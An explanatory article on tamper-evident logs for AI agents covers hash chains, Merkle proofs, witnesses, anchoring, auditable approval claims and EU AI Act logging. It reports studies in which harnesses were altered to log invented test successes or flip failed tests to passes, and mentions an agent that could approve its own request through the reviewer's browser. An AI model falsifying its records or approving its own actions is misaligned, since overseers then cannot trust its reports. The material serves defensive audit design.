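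A dishonest operator can also hold back a checkpoint to gain time to rewrite the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that catching this requires an outsider to watch whether checkpoints arrive regularly. If the firm promises one every five minutes, even when nothing has happened, a late checkpoint is easy to notice.

### A tree over eight records

Checking one record against a chain head is slow because the verifier has to recompute every later hash. A Merkle tree makes the check much faster by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, replaces the chain head in the checkpoint.

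Suppose that after the email, the agent asks to move the report to a shared folder (MOVE), the harness displays the request (VIEW) and the reviewer refuses (DENY). The log now has eight records. We can use the same pencil-and-paper fingerprints as before and combine each pair by taking the last two digits of

3 × left hash + right hash

For records 1 and 2, this is 3 × 72 + 42 = 258, or 58. The whole tree looks like this, with the root at the top:

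```
                        55
          69                          48
   58            95            17            97
72     42     36     87     96     29     47     56
ASK    SHOWN  ALLOW  SEND   DONE   MOVE   VIEW   DENY
```

Real trees use a function such as SHA-256 at every step. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, also puts a 0 in front of each record and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing. Otherwise someone could present a pair of hashes as a record.

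**Inclusion proof.** The insurer holds the checkpoint "8 records, root 55" and wants to confirm that record 3 says ALLOW. The operator supplies the record and three hashes: 87 for record 4, 58 for records 1 and 2, and 48 for records 5 to 8. The insurer then works up the tree:

1. The fingerprint of ALLOW is 36.
2. Combining it with record 4 gives 3 × 36 + 87 = 195, or 95.
3. Combining records 1 and 2 with this result gives 3 × 58 + 95 = 269, or 69.
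4. Combining this with records 5 to 8 gives 3 × 69 + 48 = 255, or 55, which matches the checkpoint.

If the operator had supplied DENY with the same three hashes, the insurer would have computed 35 instead of 55. The insurer has checked the approval without seeing any other record, which is useful if those records are confidential.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 16 records needs four hashes, and a log of a million needs about 20, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take 640 bytes.

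**Consistency proof.** The insurer also wants to know that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. When the log had five records, the first four formed one complete subtree with the hash 69, and record 5 stood alone beside it. The root was therefore 3 × 69 + 96 = 303, or 03. To show that the eight-record log still begins with those five records, the operator supplies four hashes: 69 for records 1 to 4, 96 for record 5, 29 for record 6, and 97 for records 7 and 8. The insurer uses them to rebuild both roots:

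- Old root: 3 × 69 + 96 = 303, or 03.
- New root: 3 × 96 + 29 = 317, or 17. Then 3 × 17 + 97 = 148, or 48. Finally, 3 × 69 + 48 = 255, or 55.

Both match, so the first five records are the same in both versions. If the administrator had changed record 3 to DENY before issuing the second checkpoint, the hash of records 1 to 4 would be 29 and the new root would be 35. A proof containing 29 would then produce 83 as the old root, which doesn't match the first checkpoint, and a proof containing 69 would produce 55 as the new root, which doesn't match the second. A forger could defeat the toy hash by adjusting the other numbers too, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

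A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so 21 hashes are enough for a million records.

### What the first implementation measured

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach showed how to prove efficiently that each snapshot of a growing tree extends the previous one. They called the structure a history tree. Laurie and colleagues describe their own structure as essentially the same except in how it handles incomplete trees.

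Crosby and Wallach collected four million events from thirteen of their department's servers, which produced about ten a second, and replayed them 20 times to get a log of 80 million. Their prototype returned about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in this log, while a classic hash chain might have required 800 MB.

The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core of the time. Signing a new checkpoint after every event accounted for 83% of the work, and without that step the rate rose to 10,500 events a second. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events but only 32 for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch each one from disk. The tree nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 GB to a 14.0 GB log.

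Trees also make it easier to delete old records. Log rotation breaks a chain, but a tree can keep one hash in place of each deleted branch, so the remaining records still hash to the same root. In a test on the original four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only one server's records, which removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree's nodes. With extra labels on the branches, the operator could also prove that the rules allowed each deletion. Any audit that relies on a checkpoint from the deleted period has to happen before the deletion.

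### Split views and witnesses

In a split view, also called equivocation, an operator shows different versions of a log to different people. Merkle proofs alone do not prevent this. Suppose record 3 contains ALLOW in the auditor's version, which has the checkpoint "8 records, root 55", and DENY in the insurer's version, which has the checkpoint "8 records, root 35". The operator can maintain both trees and give each reader valid inclusion and consistency proofs from the matching tree.

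The auditor and the insurer can expose it by comparing checkpoints. Two checkpoints with the same length and different roots prove misconduct, because the operator signed both. If the lengths differ, they can demand a consistency proof between the two, which the operator won't be able to produce.

But the auditor and the insurer may never talk to each other. Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who adds an event to pass the new checkpoint to the auditors immediately. The auditors then exchange checkpoints, or the operator publishes them where everyone sees the same ones. At least one auditor has to be honest, and some auditor has to examine each checkpoint. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular checkpoint, it can tamper with the events it covers.

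Witnesses do this comparison before anyone relies on a checkpoint. A witness is an independent party that co-signs checkpoints, usually as follows:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last one the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness adds its own signature and remembers the new checkpoint.
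4. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

A witness stores one checkpoint per log and never sees the records, so it can confirm that everyone is shown the same history, but not that the history is true.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses the operator has to corrupt. If there are n witnesses and readers require t signatures, any two sets of t signers share at least 2t − n witnesses. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so a split view succeeds only if every witness in the overlap is dishonest. With three signatures out of five, a single dishonest witness could be enough. With four out of five, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but readers won't accept new checkpoints while two witnesses are offline.

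### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of Merkle tree logs is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a certificate authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency makes the certificate public so that the bank can find it, but it does not stop the authority from issuing it.

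The authority submits each certificate to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include it. Browsers can refuse certificates that arrive without one. The bank, or a service it uses, checks the logs for certificates it did not request. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence that the log has misbehaved.

An approval log could work similarly. The reviewer's device could keep a signed receipt for each decision and later request proof that the log still contains it. Outside scrutiny would be harder to reproduce. Banks have a strong reason to look for false certificates, but nobody outside the accounts firm is likely to read its agent's log until something has gone wrong.

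Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could show different versions to different clients, known as a split view, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The specification does not cover remedies such as witnesses. Browser policies reduce this risk because they often require two or more timestamps for each certificate, according to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. If the timestamps come from separate logs, all of those logs have to misbehave to hide a certificate.

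Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency formally replaces the first version, but its status is "Experimental", and the IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still cites the first version when it describes current practice. *Merkle Tree Certificates* proposes a successor, a new kind of certificate with public logging built in, which would reduce the overhead of short-lived certificates and of the large signatures needed to resist quantum computers. Benjamin and colleagues published a version in March 2026, and a later one was in circulation by August. As an Internet-Draft, it may still change.

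According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, an Internet-Draft for agent logs defines a common format with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures, but does not include Merkle trees or anchoring. A firm that followed it would still have to decide who holds the checkpoints.

### Choosing an anchor

The simplest anchor is an email to someone who will keep it, but that person may lose it or side with the operator. The main alternatives are a trusted timestamp, write-once storage, a public transparency log and a blockchain. The delays below are typical orders of magnitude:

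| Anchor | Whom or what one must trust | Delay | Cost | Privacy |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Trusted timestamp | The timestamp authority | Seconds | Low | The authority sees a hash |
| Write-once storage | The storage provider | The time of an upload | Storage fees | The provider holds whatever the firm uploads |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator or its witnesses | Seconds to hours | Low | Anyone can see the hash and when it arrived |
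| Public blockchain | The network keeps running and does not reverse entries | Seconds to minutes | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per checkpoint | Anyone can see the hash and when it arrived, permanently |

An RFC 3161 timestamp is a signed statement from a trusted authority that a particular hash existed at a particular time. If the administrator rewrites November's log in December, an honest authority will not date the new version to November, so the late rewrite can be detected. But timestamps do not expose split views, because the authority signs whatever hash it receives, and an operator who prepares two versions in November can get a valid timestamp for each.

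Write-once storage, which the large cloud providers offer, prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set period has passed. It can preserve the records themselves, whereas the other anchors usually preserve only a hash. If the firm loses the log, a hash on a blockchain proves that a log existed but cannot restore it. The firm still controls who may read the storage account, so an outsider should have direct access to the checkpoints.

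Public logs and blockchains make split views harder because everyone can see the same entries. Publishing only hashes keeps the payments confidential, although the timing of checkpoints can reveal when the agent is busy. A fixed schedule avoids this.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only one of these anchors that two organisations in a dispute can use without having agreed on an intermediary beforehand. This is true of where the hash is stored, but they acknowledge that a verifier must still get the records from somewhere else and know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, who could otherwise post two histories from two accounts and later choose between them. They also accept that write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an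 auditor. The accounts firm already has contracts with its auditor and its insurer, so it would gain little from a blockchain.

The cost of anchoring depends mainly on which blockchain the firm uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchoring transactions on a test network, measured how much computation each used, and multiplied this by assumed prices. They estimated a cost of $6.89 per checkpoint on Ethereum and about a fifth of a cent on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system built on top of Ethereum. At one checkpoint every five minutes, that is about $1,983 a day on Ethereum and 66 cents on the layer-2 network. Anchoring every second on the layer-2 network would reduce the exposure from 3,000 records to 10, plus those written during the delay, and cost about $198 a day. Fees and exchange rates vary widely, so these figures are only illustrative.

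Brömme explains that the anchor time is only the latest time at which the record can have been created, so it does not show exactly when an event happened. If several agents anchor separately, the order of their entries on a blockchain may also reflect fees and network delays. To show that the approval came before the email, an investigator needs the log's own sequence numbers, which the checkpoint protects.

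### What the agent-log systems have tested

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI agents, but their tests cover only some of their claims:

| System | Measured or tested | Not tested |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Recording time, storage, four kinds of tampering, computation per blockchain anchor | Anchors other than a blockchain |
| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, September 2026) | Three kinds of tampering, storage, running time | Witnesses, verification by an independent party |
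| Black box architecture (Brömme, September 2026) | Nothing, as it is a position paper | The whole design |

NovaFabric combines a signature over the whole session, a trusted timestamp, a Merkle log and witnesses. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, verification detected a changed field, a missing signature and an altered timestamp. Each agent run took up an average of 76 KB of storage. Across 100 runs in ten scenarios, recording increased running time by an average of 3.2% (95% confidence interval: −10.5% to +16.9%). The language model ran slowly on an ordinary processor, and its speed varied too much for the tests to isolate any slowdown from recording. The software includes the witness feature, but the paper reports no measurements of it, so the claim that NovaFabric protects against split views rests only on its design.

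Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the software builds a tree and signs a blockchain transaction after every 100 events. At 10 events a second, recording would occupy roughly 0.35% of a processor core's time, most of it spent on these slow events. These figures come from artificial workloads and exclude the time to send the transaction. In a small check on 38 events from real coding sessions, the overhead was also in microseconds.

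Bindschaedler and colleagues then edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain by itself missed an edit or deletion of the last event, but adding the Merkle tree caught every change. They also created a second version of the log from each of ten starting points. The verifier accepted all ten false versions without an anchor and rejected them all with one.

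The perfect score for the last event depends on the test log's length. The log had 10,000 events, a multiple of the batch size of 100, so the last event belonged to a completed batch. If a log stopped at 10,050 events, the last 50 would not yet be in a tree or covered by an anchor. An accounts agent often stops partway through a batch, so its harness should close and anchor the batch whenever the agent finishes a task.

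## Actions the log never recorded and approvals it cannot prove

An anchored log can still be missing an email. For example, the accounts agent might write a short script that logs in to the mail server directly and sends `report.csv` to a second address. The harness records that the agent ran a script, but nobody records the email. Every hash in the log is correct and the insurer's checkpoint matches, yet anyone who relies on the log will conclude that only the auditor received the file.

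This log has integrity because its entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, but it is incomplete because the harness did not record every relevant event. Hash chains, Merkle trees and anchors protect only integrity. As Zhao and colleagues explain in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), financial auditors test separately for completeness and also for the opposite error, an entry for something that never happened.

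A log entry can also contain too little detail to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database, but not what it asked for or what the database returned. Similarly, the entry "agent sent an email" records the action but does not help an investigator work out what the auditor received.

### What agent harnesses record

*Hearsay*, a September 2026 study revised in November, examines whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the harness's record of it. The title refers to the finding that anyone relying on a record written only by the harness has to trust the harness.

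The researchers first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None had a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. Three kept an append-only audit log, but an outsider could use it only by trusting the harness. In 14 frameworks, the harness either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted parts of the record in normal operation.

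A language model did this reading, and a model from another vendor also found no framework with a tamper-evident record. People checked 33 of the first model's other scores and agreed with 26 (79%), slightly below the researchers' target of 80%. No person checked its scores for tamper-evident records. The sample also excludes Claude Code, whose source is not public.

To test what a hash chain adds, the researchers modified aider, a coding harness, so that it wrote false records in 28 runs. It left out the model's first reply in 14 runs and, in the other 14, added a paragraph in which the agent claimed to have rerun all the tests successfully. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

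SWE-agent, another coding harness, left gaps in its saved record without anyone interfering. In 28 runs, the model GPT-5.5 requested 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the record. The gaps affected 19 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. It reported each rejection to the model but saved neither the call nor the rejection. The researchers could not explain the other two missing calls.

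Most of the missing calls therefore never ran, but an investigator may still need to know about them. If the accounts agent had tried to email `report.csv` to an unknown address and the harness had rejected the call over its format, the attempt might have been the first sign that someone was steering the agent. The number of misleading records also depended on the model. By a stricter count, SWE-agent produced 4 in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. A firm that has checked its log with one model should check it again after switching to another.

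### How well readers notice a false record

The researchers tested whether careful reading would reveal such problems. They made 115 altered copies of genuine records by removing, rewriting or inventing a message. Three language models judged whether someone had changed each record after the run. Twenty volunteers did the same, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding. The models and volunteers also judged the unaltered originals, but no volunteer saw both versions of the same record.

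The last column applies the d′ formula from the tests of reviewers:

| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records flagged | d′ |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 115 (49%) | 6 of 115 (5%) | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98 of 115 (85%) | 48 of 115 (42%) | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 of 115 (49%) | 23 of 115 (20%) | 0.8 |
| Human majority | 42 of 115 (37%) | 11 of 115 (10%) | 1.0 |

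Gemini detected the most alterations, largely because it readily flagged records whether or not they had been altered. Claude was best at distinguishing altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the altered records.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether each aider record was a faithful account, it flagged all 14 that contained the invented test run. The paragraph describing those tests was suspicious because the record contained no test output. Claude flagged only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, and it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records.

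The models also overestimated how much independent support their evidence had. In the runs with GPT-5.5, Claude correctly identified the fault in the code 88% of the time. It labeled about 90% of the passages it cited as having support beyond the agent's own account, but only 60% did under fixed rules, and only 29% came from material that the harness had not written. A model can therefore reach the right conclusion about a run and still misjudge whether the record proves it.

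### Comparing two records in both directions

A second writer is a component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. For the accounts agent, the mail server could do this. Suppose it and the harness recorded the following emails one afternoon, with each file identified by its toy fingerprint:

| Mail server's record | Harness's log | Finding |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| To the auditor, file 48 | To the auditor, file 48 | The records agree |
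| To a second address, file 48 | No entry | The log omits an email |
| No entry | To a supplier, file 31 | The log contains an email that never went out |
| To the insurer, file 84 | To the insurer, file 48 | The log names the wrong file |

Comparing totals would not reveal the errors, because both records list three emails. An investigator can find the omitted email by looking up each of the server's emails in the log, and the invented one by looking up each of the log's emails in the server's record. Either search will also reveal the wrong file.

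In *Hearsay*, the second writer records activity at two points the harness cannot avoid, because it has to call the model and act on the computer. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness, and software checks the ledger and the harness's record against each other.

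For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses a total of 84 times with GPT-5.5. They then made 66 altered records, and the comparison caught 64: all 19 invented messages, 16 of 17 rewritten ones and 29 of 30 omissions. The search for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, because they were missing tool calls.

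Rules that never flag anything would also give no false alarms, so the researchers used the same rules to compare genuine records with the ledgers of other runs. The rules flagged every record.

Fixing the rules in advance matters a great deal. In an earlier test on 115 unaltered records, the exemptions that the researchers listed beforehand still left 37 false alarms. The number fell to 1 only after they read the records and added more exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. A firm that builds a second writer for its own harness will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

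The researchers also tried to defeat the comparison by giving a language model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add an undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. The comparison caught all 65 falsehoods that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence in the wrong place. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter rule that allows most sentences to match only once. The stricter rule caught all of the next 50, but it wrongly flagged a few unaltered records in other tests.

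A harness could also falsify a result before it reached either the model or the log. In 14 runs, modified software changed any failed test to a pass in this way, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result. The other part of the second writer had logged the test program's exit code, a number that reports success or failure. This exposed the false results in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

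The ledger does not hold everything. In the strictest test, the comparison missed one rewrite, which changed FAILED to PASSED in a run's last output. The harness never sent that output back to the model. The exit code would reveal a falsified test result, but not altered figures in a report. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a script made most of the alterations, so the study is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it would succeed in an accounts department.

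The second writer added only about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold only slightly more data than the record it checks, though the researchers' version took up nearly three times as much space.

A second writer can lose entries too. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, each independent witness numbers its entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. A skipped number then shows that an entry was lost, but numbering does not help with a channel that has no witness.

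Approvals are such a channel in most harnesses. When a reviewer clicks approve, the click goes straight to the harness and is neither a message to the model nor a new program. If the harness logged an approval that nobody gave, the ledger from *Hearsay* might contain nothing that contradicts it.

### The claim that a person approves every external email

Zhao and colleagues examine what it would take to check such approvals, using an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can test this claim as written, because it does not specify the period it covers, what counts as approval or which records would prove or disprove it.

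They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records needed, who writes them and whether an auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with policy P-7, version 3. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the email goes out. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

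The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. It is "supported" if they show that the auditor has found every email and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record. The case goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration does not show what the agent sent |
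| B | All three logs agree on one email and its approval | This email complied, but the auditor must still check the others |
| C | The agent's log has a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

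In state D, it would be wrong to report a violation, because the lost log may have contained the grant. The email in state C would also be undecidable if the missing hour had come before it and a grant from that hour would still have been valid, because the auditor could not rule out such a grant.

### A click and a grant

The email in state C went to a press address after a user named Alvarez apparently confirmed it in the agent's chat window. The confirmation may be genuine, but the auditor's only evidence of it comes from the agent's own software.

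For a grant, the person signs in to the authorization server, which a different team runs. The server records the approval in its own log and issues a signed token for that recipient and attachment. The agent can present the token but cannot forge it. An IETF working group's draft standard states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

The verdict in state C is only that the evidence contradicts compliance with P-7. If Alvarez did click, a person approved that email in the ordinary sense of the firm's original statement. Zhao and colleagues stress that the missing grant does not show that Alvarez did not intend to send the email.

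Rewriting a claim to make it precise can also leave out important cases. P-7 covers only emails with attachments, so an accounts agent could paste four thousand payments into the body of an email without breaking the policy. A careful reader should compare the rewritten claim with the original promise before looking at the verdict.

### Why one party's records cannot support the claim

If the only evidence comes from the people who run the agent and from its own software, no amount of it can establish that every email had an approval. The proof by Zhao and colleagues imagines two versions of March:

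1. In the first version, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. The log lists both, and the claim is true.
2. In the second version, the agent also sent a third email without a grant, and the log omits it. The claim is false.
3. The auditor receives exactly the same log in both versions, so any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable".

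Signing, chaining and anchoring the log do not reveal actions it never recorded, because the signatures and checkpoints cover only the entries it contains and are identical whether or not an unrecorded action took place. Similarly, if only the agent's software records approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether a person approved everything in a given month or the software wrote the approvals itself.

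A gateway that records every email makes the two versions distinguishable, because its log would contain the third email. Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. An email that definitely came from the agent and a complete log of grants with none for that email are enough, even if every other record is missing.

The proof is about certainty, so "undecidable" does not mean that the claim is probably false. An insurer who knows the firm well might reasonably believe its log. Financial auditors routinely rely on samples and disregard small errors, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave sampling and the size of errors out of their method.

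### How safe the assumptions are

A second writer can settle the claim only if, among other things, it does not falsify its record and the people who run the agent cannot alter that record. In the invented case, the gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent, though different teams run them. A small accounts firm may have one administrator for all three, who could remove the same email from every log. The second record would then help against a faulty harness or a misbehaving agent, but not against the administrator.

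Someone outside the firm would be a better second writer. In *Hearsay*, the company that provided the model kept its own copy of each call, and all 708 copies from the strictest test matched the ledger exactly. But in later tests of two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. For email, an outside mail provider or the recipient's server could have a copy.

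The argument also assumes that no email can bypass the gateway. The script at the start of this section would not bypass a gateway that carries all outgoing mail, but an upload to a shared folder would. In *Hearsay*, the researchers blocked every network connection except the one through the logging software, and no other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A firm could isolate its agent in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the gateway check for a grant before delivering anything, which would stop an unapproved email instead of just recording it.

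An approval from a signed-in account also doesn't prove that the account's owner gave it. A colleague could approve a request from the owner's unlocked computer. An agent that can control the reviewer's browser might approve its own request, and the authorization server would record a valid grant. Requiring a passkey or fingerprint for each approval would make both harder.

Finally, the model assumes that the agent's side may omit actions from the log but never adds ones that didn't happen. This assumption can fail, since the modified aider harness recorded a test run that never happened. A firm would rarely gain from inventing an email that breaks its own policy, but a harness could log an email that the mail server then rejected. An auditor should therefore confirm that an email was delivered before treating it as a violation. In state C, the gateway's log provided that confirmation.

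The case is a teaching example, and nobody ran an agent or tested the method. Zhao and colleagues propose a test in which auditors examine records with known violations after someone has deleted fields or entire logs. The test would measure how often the auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or a second writer.

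The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk systems in use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both articles shortly before they were due to apply on August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and access to essential services. They apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that emails reports to an auditor is probably not high-risk, but one that screens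 job applicants probably is.

Two standards should eventually give more detail about logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes both as relevant to Article 12:

| Standard | Scope | Status |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems | Under publication, in the final production steps |
| prEN 18229-1 | Requirements and guidance on logging for organisations that sell or use AI systems | Awaiting approval in late September 2026, with publication listed for May 30, 2027 |

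The description and status of the international standard come from ISO, although Zhao and colleagues still described it as a final draft in September 2026. The listing for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives the European standard's publication date. If the standard is published then, companies with Annex III systems will have about six months to apply it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is voluntary guidance, recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, and that the organisations deploying agents make those logs tamper-evident. This would give an investigator a detailed record that is hard to alter unnoticed. But developers and deployers both have an interest in how the agent appears, so a firm that follows the guidance still needs to decide who outside both groups will keep a second record.

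Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only what the verdict depends on. For an email, the recipient, time, sender and attachment's hash would often be enough. A full second copy of four thousand payments would be another place where the payment details could leak.

### What the approver understood

Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, and an ordinary log contains little evidence even of that. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a record of an action and its permission does not show whether a person could have intervened. That depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to stop the action. A firm can log both, for example by recording who was entitled to refuse the email, when the request appeared on their screen and when the harness would have acted.

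It is harder to show that reviewers were aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions how authorities could enforce this duty, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider could warn about over-reliance in the manual, and a firm could have every reviewer sign the warning, without changing how reviewers handle their fiftieth request of the day.

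Suppose the accounts firm does everything right. The authorization server's log contains a grant for the auditor's address and the exact hash of `report.csv`. A reviewer approved the grant with a passkey 40 seconds after the request appeared, and the mail provider's record matches it. The firm can prove that this file went to this address with this person's approval, but not that the reviewer realised it contained individual payments. The firm can use seeded test requests to estimate how often the reviewer notices such files, but not to establish whether they noticed this one. An investigator would have to ask the reviewer, who may not remember the request and, after a leak, has a reason to say the screen was unclear.

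## Recovering after a log breaks

All of this evidence depends on logs that still verify. When one fails, the firm has to find out which records it can still trust and give later records a sound starting point. It usually can't tell at first whether an intruder, a faulty disk or a bug caused the failure, so it should begin the same way in every case:

1. **Stop consequential actions.** The harness blocks emails, payments and deletions, because nobody could rely on its record of them. The agent can go on reading files if a separate machine logs this.
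2. **Preserve the damaged log.** Someone other than the log's administrator copies it before anyone repairs or restarts anything, hashes the copy and sends the hash to an outsider.
3. **Find the last record covered by a good checkpoint.** The verifier recomputes the chain and compares it with the checkpoints that outsiders hold.
4. **Bound the damage.** The first checkpoint that doesn't match, or the first record that fails, limits where the change can be.
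5. **Compare other copies.** Backups, receipts and the records of a second writer may show what the damaged part originally contained.
6. **Open a new segment.** The firm starts a new log that openly states where the old one broke.

Restarting a broken log can make the damage worse. DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, had a database fault in its public certificate logs. *Yeti CT log database issue* (Rowley, 2022) reported that the logs would probably collapse if the machine rebooted.

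The first record of the new segment links it to the old log. If the firm can verify only the first 8,000 of 10,000 records, that record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
| :--- | :--- |
| Segment | 2 |
| Last verified head | The hash of record 8,000 |
| Gap | Records 8,001 to 10,000 |
| Preserved copy | The SHA-256 hash of the damaged log |
| Cause | Unknown, but the log doesn't match the checkpoint at record 9,000 |
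| New key | The public key for checking signatures in segment 2 |

The firm anchors this record and waits for confirmation before the agent resumes sending email. The firm needs a new key because an intruder may have copied the old one. Without the segment number, the firm might sign two different records numbered 8,001, which would look like a split view.

A dishonest administrator could abuse this procedure by damaging the log on purpose and declaring a gap where the incriminating records used to be. The insurer should therefore confirm the new key with someone else at the firm and ask for an explanation if gaps keep appearing.

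### Why recomputing the chain destroys evidence

The quickest way to make the verifier pass is to recompute every hash from the damaged record onwards. Suppose row 3 of the toy log for `report.csv` reads DENY but its stored hash is still 28. An administrator who recomputes the chain replaces the 28 with 48, and the chain head changes from 26 to 06. A forger trying to hide the approval would produce the same log, so nobody could later tell the repair from a forgery.

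Recomputing also removes the best clue to the original record. An investigator can use the stored 28 to test a guess about row 3's original contents. ALLOW gives 3 × 63 + 3 + 36 = 228, or 28, which matches. In a real log, if only the decision has changed, the investigator may need to try only "approved" and "denied", leaving the other fields as they are. With SHA-256, a match would be practically conclusive if a checkpoint confirms the stored hash. After the recomputation, the log contains only 48, which matches the false version.

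### One edited record

Suppose the log has 10,000 records, and the insurer holds checkpoints for records 8,000 and 9,000. Someone has edited record 8,412 without changing any of the stored hashes.

The verifier reports one fault, because the content of record 8,412 no longer matches its stored hash. Record 8,413 still passes because its hash covers the stored hash of record 8,412, not the content directly. The rest of the chain also passes, and the hash of record 9,000 matches the checkpoint. Together, these results authenticate records 8,413 to 9,000 and the stored hash of record 8,412. Records 9,001 to 10,000 are consistent with the chain, but no checkpoint covers them, and none did before the edit.

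If this edit was the only change, the firm has lost one record. But the log alone can't prove it was the only change, because the fault also weakens the evidence for the 411 records between the first checkpoint and record 8,412. A forger could have changed record 8,300, recomputed the hashes up to record 8,411 and corrected the previous hash stored in record 8,412. The verifier would then report the same single fault.

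Finding the original record 8,412 would settle this. If the original, combined with the hash of record 8,411, gives the stored hash of record 8,412, then it and the 411 records before it are genuine. A Merkle tree avoids the problem because each record has its own hash in the tree. If those hashes survive and match the checkpoint, the other records can still be verified after one is edited.

### A rewritten chain

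Now suppose an intruder changed record 8,412 and recomputed every hash from there to the end. The log passes all its internal checks. The hash of record 8,000 matches the first checkpoint, but the hash of record 9,000 doesn't match the second.

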